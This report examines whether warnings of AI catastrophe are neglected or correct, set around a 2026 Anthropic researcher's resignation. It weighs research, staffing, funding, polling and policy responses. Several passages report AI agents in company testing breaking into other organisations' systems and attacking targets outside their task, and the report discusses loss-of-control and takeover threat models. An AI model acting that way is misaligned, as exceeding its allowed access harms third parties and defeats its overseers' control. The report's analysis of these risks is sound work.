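# Are warnings about AI being neglected, and will they prove right?

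## What a Cassandra warning is and which AI warnings are in question

In the week of 8 September 2026 an old argument about artificial intelligence (AI) reached a far larger public than before. People disagree over whether AI could do catastrophic harm, up to killing everyone, and over whether governments, companies and the public are ignoring those who warn of it. On the Tuesday of that week Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on the social platform X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Before that he had worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The two companies, he wrote, "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He also wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The fullest text of his posts is in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon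 and Evan Hubinger?*

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what the people responsible for them intend. Hubinger added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*.

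News reports soon confused the two men. In an Associated Press explainer, *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*, Veiga (2026) credited the 10% estimate to Coxon and referred to two "former" Anthropic safety researchers. In the posts, the estimate is Hubinger's, and Hubinger still had his job. Coxon worked not on safety but on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from vast quantities of text. NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* said Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic, but he had spent four months there, as he told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026).

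The mix-up matters because the two statements are different kinds of evidence. Coxon's posts contain no probability. He reported what his colleagues believe, some of it from private conversation, and wrote that people at Anthropic carry on because they think nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety. He feared that the pressure to race would force it to cut corners later. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, similarly notes that Coxon never called the companies' safety work fake, only inadequate to the pressure on it. Axios called him a whistleblower, but he exposed no hidden wrongdoing and mostly offered a forecast. Hubinger's figure is also a forecast, from someone whose job is to work on the problem, and he gave no calculation for it.

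Both men were talking about future systems. Hubinger wrote that the risk from present models is low, and Coxon told CNN that today's models could do serious damage to infrastructure but lack the intelligence to cause extinction, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. They fear superintelligence, meaning AI that outdoes the best human experts at practically every intellectual task. They expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps on their own, running programs and using the internet, would do much of that research. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) treats self-improving AI as hypothetical, whereas Hubinger wrote that the process was already happening, and faster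 than Anthropic had thought. Both can be right, since AI can do much of the research long before it does all of it unsupervised.

The fear is older than the AI companies. Alan Turing, the British mathematician and pioneer of computing, predicted in 1951 that AI would eventually take control from humans. In 1960 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that intelligent machines would pursue objectives of their own and that people would be unable to stop them. Veiga summarises both warnings. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025), a critical re-examination of the argument, traces its modern form to I. J. Good in 1965 and Nick Bostrom in 2014. In that form, an "intelligence explosion" leads to a superintelligence whose goals are lethal to people. In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety issued a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should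 be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 researchers and executives signed it, including the chief executives of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI, Sam Altman. Seventy-five years have passed since Turing's prediction without a catastrophe, but most of them are very weak evidence either way, because he gave no date and was talking about machines that nobody had yet built.

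### Cassandra's warning

In Greek myth, Cassandra was a daughter of Priam, king of Troy. The god Apollo taught her prophecy in the hope of winning her favours, and when she refused him he "deprived her prophecy of power to persuade", according to the mythographer Apollodorus (translation from the Perseus digital library). The story is not in Homer, and Brouwers's *Wretched Cassandra* traces the earliest familiar version to a tragedy from a little before the middle of the fifth century BC. In the best-known episode, which Brouwers also retells, Cassandra warned the Trojans that Greek soldiers were inside the Wooden Horse, but they brought it into the city and Troy fell.

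In Aeschylus' *Agamemnon* (in the 1926 translation), Cassandra complains that since her offence "I could persuade no one of anything". Yet the old men of the chorus listen to her, pity her and recognise the past crimes she describes. They can't follow her when she turns to the murder about to happen, and when she tells them outright that they will see Agamemnon dead, they beg her to be quiet. She answers their disbelief by predicting that they will soon call her "all too true a prophetess", and Agamemnon is killed shortly afterwards.

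A Cassandra warning is one that was correct and that people did not act on in time. The play's audience knows that Cassandra is right because a god gave her the gift of prophecy. People hearing a real warning have no such assurance, so they can call it a Cassandra warning only afterwards. Anyone who uses the name in advance is claiming that the warning is correct. Hearing a warning is also different from heeding it. People have heard a warning when they know of it and discuss it, as the chorus did with Cassandra's, and they have heeded it when they change what they do because of it.

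| | People heeded it | People did not heed it in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | Ozone: scientists warned in the 1970s that man-made chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. Governments agreed on controls in 1987, and the layer is recovering. | The space shuttle Challenger: in January 1986 engineers warned that cold could make the booster rockets' seals fail. Managers launched anyway, and all seven crew died. **This is a Cassandra warning.** |
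| **Wrong** | Swine flu: in 1976 scientists warned of a possible pandemic. The United States vaccinated 43 million people, and the pandemic never came. | Judgment Day: the American radio preacher Harold Camping announced it for 21 May 2011. Most people carried on as usual, and nothing happened. |

Both warnings in the bottom row were false alarms: the danger did not exist, or was far smaller than the person giving the warning had stated. The term describes the outcome, and the reasoning behind a false alarm may still have been good. The virologist who raised the swine flu alarm still defends it in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century* as the best that science could offer at the time. The ozone warning is the most securely classified of the four, because the trend reported in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* is what the scientists said would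 follow from controls. But a self-defeating warning prompts the action that prevents the harm, and so looks mistaken later, as the alarm over the Y2K computer bug does to some people.

Some disasters fit no cell because nobody assembled the signs into a warning. *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), by a former counterterrorism specialist, compares the recent AI incidents with the signs before the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were visible but which officials failed to combine into a picture compelling enough to act on. AI is no longer in that position, because people have stated the warnings plainly, whatever their faults.

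### Neglected, or true?

Whether a warning is neglected and whether it is true are questions that need different evidence. We can judge neglect by comparing money, staff, laws and conduct with what the danger deserves, but to judge whether the warning is true we have to examine the danger itself. Commentators often answer both questions at once. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman accuses liberals, journalists and academics of doing to AI what the political right did to climate change. He calls this denial, but the charge holds only if the threat is real, since it would be sensible to ignore an imaginary one.

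The Coxon affair shows fairly clearly that public attention is a poor guide to truth. In March 2026 a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy was titled *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Six months later more than 100 million people saw Coxon's posts within days, and politicians of both American parties were responding. Yet his message was hardly new. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the affair with earlier resignations. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 reached about a million in two days. Between those resignations and Coxon's posts, public opinion had turned against data centres, which gave a warning about AI companies a more receptive audience.

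Lichtenberg also uses the idea of an "availability cascade", from the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People find a claim more plausible as they keep encountering it, so they repeat it, and others then encounter it more often. This happens as easily with false claims as with true ones, so Coxon's audience does not make him more credible than Leike or Sharma. Camping's case shows that being ignored is not a sign of being right either, though people who feel unheard often treat it as one.

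A speaker's motive is also only weak evidence of whether a warning is true. Huamani (2026) notes in *'Gambling with our lives'* that sceptics see the companies' talk of danger as a way to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon denied that his post was a marketing stunt, and he left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, although he kept his equity in OpenAI. That is some reason to think he is sincere, but sincere people are often wrong, and a warning can be true even if the person giving it stands to gain.

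The two questions are linked in one way, because whether a warning is neglected depends on how likely the harm is as well as how bad it would be. An unlikely harm can still be neglected. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2% thinks the warning will probably not come true, but may still think the risk calls for far more work than anyone is doing.

### The AI warnings as claims

"AI risk" covers several dangers, and people inside the industry warn of different ones. Veiga sorts the doomsday scenarios into AI that takes control and AI in the hands of hostile states or criminals. Amodei's long essay on the subject has five headings, which Roughly Daily's *The best way to predict the future is to invent it* lists: autonomous AI, destructive use, seizure of power, economic disruption and indirect effects on society. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports,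 resigned in October 2026 with complaints about its safety culture, and extinction was not his main worry, according to *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi). The table below states the main warnings in a form that evidence could support or contradict.

| Warning | The claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | AI systems will act against human intentions in ways that people cannot correct or stop. At the extreme, humanity dies out or permanently loses its say. | AI agents that keep operating, or gain money and computing power, after their operators try to stop them |
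| Misuse in biology | AI will enable people without expert training to make a weapon that spreads disease. | An attack, or a foiled plot, whose planners could not have got as far without AI |
| Misuse in cyberattack | AI will let attackers break into systems faster than defenders can repair them. | Rising damage from attacks in which AI did work that used to need skilled people |
| Concentration of power | A company, a government or a small group will use AI to gain power that courts, voters and rivals cannot check. | Rulers or firms replacing the officials, soldiers or workers who could have refused them |
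| Mass job loss | AI will remove jobs faster than the economy creates new ones. | A lasting rise in unemployment, led by the occupations that AI can do |
| Manipulation and false content | AI persuasion and fakes will change beliefs or votes, or make real evidence easy to dismiss. | Measured shifts in opinion outside the laboratory |
| Harm to individual users | Chatbots will deepen mental illness, encourage self-harm or foster dependence. | More harm among users than among similar people who do not use them |
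| Unfair automated decisions | AI that helps decide on jobs, loans, benefits or policing will wrong some groups more than others. | Higher error rates for those groups, compared with the human decisions that AI replaces |

The disputes over job loss, manipulation, harm to users and unfair decisions are about how much harm occurs and whether AI causes it. A recession can raise unemployment even without AI, and a person may turn to a chatbot because they are already troubled. Researchers can test these warnings each year as new data come in.

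Warnings about loss of control are harder to judge because the term covers events of very different sizes. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing. Coxon called the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face a warning shot, meaning a smaller event that shows a larger danger is real while there is still time to act. The two sides dispute whether it does show that. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems have the beginnings of some of the abilities needed to escape human control, but are still too weak to do so. It called the likelihood of the risk "unusually ambiguous", as Veiga reports. No one would be left to confirm a warning of extinction, so the evidence has to come from earlier steps, namely whether AI research speeds itself up, whether the resulting systems are hard to align,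 and whether people can still switch them off. Each step rests on assumptions that writers on the subject often leave unstated, and *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) is a review devoted to identifying them.

A probability is also hard to check. If the true chance of extinction within the decade is 10%, then nine times in ten humanity will survive to 2036, and a forecaster who gave the right number will look like an alarmist. Coxon and Amodei gave nearer dates for lesser events. Coxon told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Amodei, calling for a slower pace on 12 September, said that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing the internet within six to twelve months, that is, between March and September 2027. He made this conditional on companies not giving more time to safeguards, so an uneventful summer would count against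 him only if they had carried on as before.

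## How much attention each AI risk receives

It is easier to measure whether a warning is neglected than whether it is true, but no single number is enough. Four measures of attention are how many papers scientists write about a risk, how many people organisations hire to work on it, how much donors give, and how worried the public is. These measures often differ, and each is incomplete.

### Research papers

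In 2026 researchers had a language model classify all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. The model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share of safety papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, not counting that year's NeurIPS).

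The model then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics, and six topics account for 89% of the papers. Interpretability, which studies what goes on inside a model, has 657 papers. Alignment training has 457, defence against inputs designed to fool a model has 298, and red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults, has 286. Safeguards have 199, and scalable oversight, which looks for ways to supervise systems that outdo their supervisors, has 164. Scheming and deception, where a model hides its aims or misleads the people overseeing it, has 34 papers. Control, meaning methods that keep a model from doing damage even if it is trying to, has nine. Biological risk has three and the welfare of AI systems has two.

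Part of the growth in safety papers probably has a commercial explanation. A chatbot that follows instructions and resists manipulation sells better, so a company would pay for alignment training and red-teaming even if it thought talk of extinction was nonsense. The growth is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that researchers are heeding the warnings about loss of control. Most of it also comes from outside the community that issues those warnings. Known safety organisations or funders were behind five of the nine papers in 2019, but only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text could be checked. The warnings may have persuaded mainstream scientists, but the counts are also consistent with scientists turning to these topics anyway because language models made them practical and interesting.

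The count of three papers on biology certainly understates the work on that risk. Each paper gets only one topic, so a test of whether a model helps people handle pathogens may be counted among the 55 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations. Biologists mostly publish outside these conferences, and some results are too hazardous to publish. Counting conference papers also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much safety research appears. The boundary of the safety class is unclear too, since papers on unfair decisions fall under ethics and many on false content fall under truthfulness, so 8.3% is not the share of research on all of AI's harms.

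### People

Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full time on AI safety in 2022, 300 on technical research and 100 on policy, governance and advocacy. His update, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), puts the total at about 1,100, with 600 in technical work and 500 in non-technical work. He listed the organisations he could find, about 70 technical and nearly 50 non-technical, and made what he calls an intuitive guess at the number of full-time staff at each, based on its team page, LinkedIn presence and research output.

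Commenters thought the estimate was too low. It lists ten people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there counted about 18. It lists 30 technical staff at Google DeepMind, but another commenter thought the safety team alone had more than 40. Many Chinese groups are missing, as are academics who work on safety without calling it that. One commenter also noticed that each new version of the estimate raises the figures for past years. Earlier versions seemed to have missed people, so the commenter inferred that the true number was still 50–100% higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical workers instead of 600. McAleese replied that part of the revision came from his method, since the new model gives every organisation its present size for each year since it was founded, which weakens the inference but doesn't refute it.

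The list also overcounts in places. It includes 25 people at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Overall, the estimate is probably still too low, and it is more than a year old. Research fellowship programs in the field expect 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish in 2026, though finishing a fellowship does not guarantee a job.

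The definition of a safety worker affects the count more than any of these corrections. A Bloomberg opinion column from March 2026, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, used a count by the business-intelligence firm Glass.ai, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3% of their more than 11,000 employees. Its broad definition included security staff, people who protect users' mental health and fellows on temporary contracts. It counted 119 safety workers at Anthropic, compared with McAleese's 40. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the figures too low but declined to supply their own. Anthropic said that 119 "materially understates" the number of its people whose day job is reducing risks from advanced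 AI.

Anthropic may well be right, but outsiders can't check, and an employee who splits the week evenly between making a model more capable and making it safer is hard to classify. Growth rates are a little easier to compare than totals, because the same method produces both the first and last counts. McAleese finds technical safety staff growing by 21% a year. A commenter compared this with figures suggesting that capabilities staff grow by 30–40% a year. If both are right, safety workers were a shrinking share of the field even as their number rose.

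Neither count breaks staff down by risk. McAleese's categories are methods and kinds of organisation, such as interpretability or advocacy. One interpretability researcher may be working to prevent loss of control, misuse and biased decisions at once.

### Money

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), kept by the charitable grants platform Manifund, lists 13 funders and was last updated on 1 November 2026. Its figures add up to about $566 million for 2025, with about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Some money is counted twice, because funders give through one another, and many entries are best guesses from public information.

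Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided $409 million, or 72%, of the 2025 total by the bulletin's count. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) uses a narrower definition and reports $168 million for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. The funder expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, as much as in all of 2025.

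Much of this money comes from people who were already convinced, though it looks like a sudden rush of concern. An earlier edition of the bulletin, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), posted on the forum LessWrong in July, says that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time, and that AI's rising prominence had not yet brought in many newly convinced donors. Moskovitz is also paying $29 million of the $63 million that another funder on the list, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, recommended in its main 2026 round. There are some newcomers, such as the German investor Jan Beckers, who in September committed €50 million over three to seven years. Still, if Moskovitz and Tuna changed their minds, more than half of the expected 2026 total would be in doubt.

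The sums are small compared with investment in AI. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026), and global corporate investment more than doubled that year. The U.S. figure is about 500 times the $566 million.

The ratio is rough, mainly because the $566 million leaves out what AI companies spend on safety themselves. That spending is hard to add. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown*, for example, divides the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese companies into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else, with no separate figure for safety. If 3% of the $285.9 billion went to safety, roughly the share of staff that Glass.ai counted as working on it, the ratio would be about 30 to 1. Including spending by government institutes and universities would lower it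 a little more.

The investment figure also leaves out other countries and what large companies such as Google spend from their own revenue. But much of the money it counts pays for running products rather than making models more powerful. So the 500 to 1 ratio compares American private investment with independent safety funding, and the ratio of all AI work to all safety work could be several times lower. The bulletin's expected total for 2026 would bring the 500 to 1 ratio down to about 150 to 1 if investment stayed the same, or about 300 to 1 if it doubled.

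Funding is also split unevenly among the risks, but not in the same way as the conference papers. Very few of those papers cover biology, while Coefficient Giving's biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and passed $150 million by September 2026. These grants cover all biological dangers, not only those involving AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave 86% of its 2025 money to AI and 7% to biology, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

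Groups that work on AI's present harms have different funders. In 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, a three-year grant of $1.33 million. That November, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms but set no timetable. The pledge may be larger or smaller than the funding for work on loss of control in the same period, depending on how quickly the foundations paid it out.

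### Public concern

Several American polls came out in the weeks after Coxon resigned, and in all of them most respondents were worried about AI. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The political data analyst David Shor found that 64% of voters thought it very or somewhat likely that AI could pose such a threat, and that 80% thought widespread job loss within five to ten years was that likely.

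These results depend heavily on the polls' wording. "Could pose a threat" is easy to agree with, and people can be concerned about something they think is unlikely, so none of the polls shows that two-thirds of Americans expect extinction.

In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. Quinnipiac found the same order. Few people in the CBS survey wanted to stop AI, which most thought the country needed in order to compete, and the most common preference was to slow it down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 55% said that slowing down would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The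 same poll found that 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. That rise, over a month of dramatic warnings about AI, is about the size of the sampling error.

Concern about AI ending humanity has grown among American liberals but not among conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of liberals were concerned in 2023 and 61% by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%.

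People can also worry about a risk without making it a priority. Mowshowitz's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes figures from Shor, who ranked 39 issues by their importance to voters. AI had gained as much in one week as in the whole year before, and had reached 22nd place, about level with crime. That ranking would give a politician a reason to hold a hearing on AI, but not yet to fight an election on it. All of these polls were also taken when public interest was at a peak. After interest in extinction surged in spring 2023, Google searches on the subject fell back, and the same may happen again.

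News coverage is harder to break down by risk than opinion is. The closest thing to a running count is the tally of documented AI incidents in Stanford HAI's report, which rose from 233 in 2024 to 362 in 2025. Incident databases draw largely on press reports, so the rise reflects journalists' interest as well as the amount of harm. The tally also leans towards present dangers because it can't include catastrophes that haven't happened.

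### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Since 2023, many critics have argued that attention to extinction reduces the attention given to AI's other harms. They reason that the public, newsrooms and legislatures can deal with only so much at once, and that extinction takes up more than its share because it is a gripping subject. They add that biased decisions, fake images and lost jobs are happening now and have remedies, whereas extinction is speculative. The focus on extinction also benefits AI companies, they say, because the companies would rather discuss a hypothetical superintelligence than the products they already sell.

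A 2023 *Nature* editorial asked people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* criticises the editorial and quotes a similar *Washington Post* article about students who had become fixated on one kind of catastrophe "to the exclusion of many others". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a committee of the British House of Lords later said fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. It argues that the wealthy countries of the global North have put extinction first, to the detriment of people in the global South, where disinformation has already done damage.

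The argument depends on the contested assumption that attention to one AI danger reduces attention to the others. Attention to a new danger might instead come from subjects unrelated to AI. It might even increase attention to other AI dangers, if someone who starts to worry about superintelligence also comes to distrust the chatbot they use. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes that view. For two years, people on both sides made their claims with hardly any evidence.

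Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about existential risk draw attention away from AI's immediate harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in all. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States; the second, that May, had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain; and the third, in June, had 4,800 in the United States. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the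 outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

Contrary to what the critics' view implies, people who had read headlines about extinction did not, on the whole, rate immediate harms lower than the control group did. In both experiments that used a five-point scale, the headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the smaller rise was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

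In the second experiment, the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, as the critics would expect. The corrected *p*-value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the effect; the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and indistinguishable from zero. Hoes and Gilardi call their findings on immediate harms mixed, which is a fairer description than the flat denial in their title. The experiments found no consistent sign of distraction, and they make a large effect on readers' opinions unlikely.

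The experiments can't show whether distraction happens where the critics mostly fear it. Participants rated each risk on its own scale, so they could rate one higher without rating another lower, whereas a legislature that spends a month on one bill can't spend that month on another. They were also members of the public recruited through a survey site, not the editors, grant-makers and ministers who decide what gets covered and funded. They read five headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments didn't test the effect of years of repetition. Nor could the experiments detect whether coverage of one risk crowds out another in newsrooms, because the researchers chose the headlines. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi and Hoes make a more modest claim than their paper's title does. Hoes says there that discussion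 of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones.

The evidence about institutions is thin and comes mostly from the first months after the 2023 warnings. Google searches for algorithmic bias and AI ethics rose after that spring. The Ford Foundation's 2023 grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was more than twice its 2021 grant, and covered three years instead of five. By contrast, the British government's AI summit in November 2023 gave three of its four round tables on risk to catastrophic dangers, although the organisers said that other bodies were better placed to handle the rest. The American executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job loss as well as catastrophe. This evidence cannot show what would have happened without the extinction warnings, and because grants take months to arrange, the 2023 figures might be too early to show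 a loss. Still, the strongest version of the claim, that present harms would drop off the agenda, did not come true in that period.

If anything, extinction is the risk that struggles to get the public's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement because people avoid thinking about their own death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't relate the warnings to their own lives. When the team tested messages on 1,063 people, those about lost jobs, damaged relationships and mental health raised concern more than messages about extinction did. The September 2026 polls complicate that finding, since they came just after a warning about extinction had drawn a larger audience than any before it, though a surge of a few weeks is not lasting engagement.

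### The risks side by side

The table shows these measures for each of the eight warnings. A dash means none of the counts above separates out that risk. The staff column has many dashes because both headcounts group people by employer or method. Entries that begin with "probably" are inferences from the kind of work involved.

| Risk | Research | Staff | Money | Public concern (US, September 2026) |
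|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 34 papers on scheming and 9 on control; 1,278 on interpretability, alignment training and oversight bear on it less directly | Probably most of the 600 or more technical workers | Probably most of the $566 million that safety funders gave in 2025 | 64–73% see or fear a threat to human survival |
| Misuse in biology | 3 papers, certainly an undercount | – | $65 million from the largest funder in 2025, for biological dangers of every kind | People using AI to do harm worries more Americans than AI acting alone |
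| Misuse in cyberattack | No topic of its own | Some of the 373 at four companies | Part of the largest funder's $351 million | As for biology |
| Concentration of power | Some of the 26 papers on policy and governance | Some of the 500 non-technical workers | – | – |
| Mass job loss | Outside the safety class | – | The OpenAI Foundation is developing a separate programme | 80% think widespread loss likely within five to ten years |
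| Manipulation and false content | Mostly in the truthfulness class | – | – | Among the leading worries in the 2024 experiments |
| Harm to individual users | – | Some of the 373 at four companies | One of four priorities in the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience work, for young people | Mental health was among the messages that raised concern in 2025 |
| Unfair automated decisions | In the ethics and fairness class | Some of the 500 non-technical workers | Grants of about $1 million each, and a pledge of more than $200 million in 2023 | Among the leading worries in the 2024 experiments |

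## What companies and governments have done after being warned

In October 2025 the White House treated Anthropic's warnings as a business tactic. David Sacks, the president's adviser on AI, accused the company's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example by winning rules that only the largest firms can afford to obey. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought that Clark and Amodei meant what they said and that the two sides disagreed about the technology. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Amodei signed the same safety agreement at the White House. The president had plainly heard the warnings by then, but whether he or anyone else has heeded them depends on what they changed in response. Most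 of the relevant events fall between July and December 2026.

### The July statement

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-ins, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement eventually signed by more than 1,300 people, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signers did not mention the break-ins. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Their only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the frontier, which means deliberately slowing the development of the most advanced models.

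The signers wanted the means to slow down but disagreed about whether to use them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* highlights Danny Sawyer of Google, who called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. The signatures are therefore strong evidence that insiders want to be able to slow down, but weaker evidence that they want to slow down now.

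OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the statement, Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately reply (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Altman said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (the simulated tasks on which it trains models by trial and error) for several weeks. These pauses were short, but they are clear cases of companies changing what they did because something had alarmed them.

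Some legislators also reacted. On 4 August the Democratic congressman Josh Gottheimer cited the break-ins when he called for mandatory rules, in *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026). On 3 September the sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI wrote that the incidents should be "a warning shot to us all", in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

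### Amodei's call and Trump's answer

On 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay telling his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since roughly the summer. The second was that the agents in the OpenAI incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task and sacrificed themselves for the group, so an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators inside each company with access like an employee's, limits on the pace of progress agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step.

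Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause that others called for in 2023. Nobody could have used the time, he argued, because that year's models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone, which made them poor subjects for alignment research. He now thinks that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His argument about 2023 is fair for laboratory research but poor for laws, inspectors and treaties, which take years to set up and which governments could have started on without a powerful model to study.

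Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But none of them named a future model it would delay as a result, according to TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had released new frontier models that month. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that bank supervisors matter because the government can punish the bank, while evaluators invited by a company have no such power behind them. Karpf added that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

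Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown. He called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Vice-President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation struck him as "a bit of a Trojan horse". Their suspicion has a respectable basis in economics, since George Stigler argued half a century ago that industries generally acquire the regulation that governs them. But it fits this case less well, because companies usually profit from regulation by loading costs onto smaller rivals, and Amodei's later proposals would bind only the frontier companies and exempt smaller ones.

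Trump conceded the day after the essay that some regulation was necessary, Veiga reports. That concession became the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Companies that sign it agree to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, bring in an outside auditor and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the process. The controls must cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they weren't meant to enter. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes a clause that allows these steps to become law "over time".

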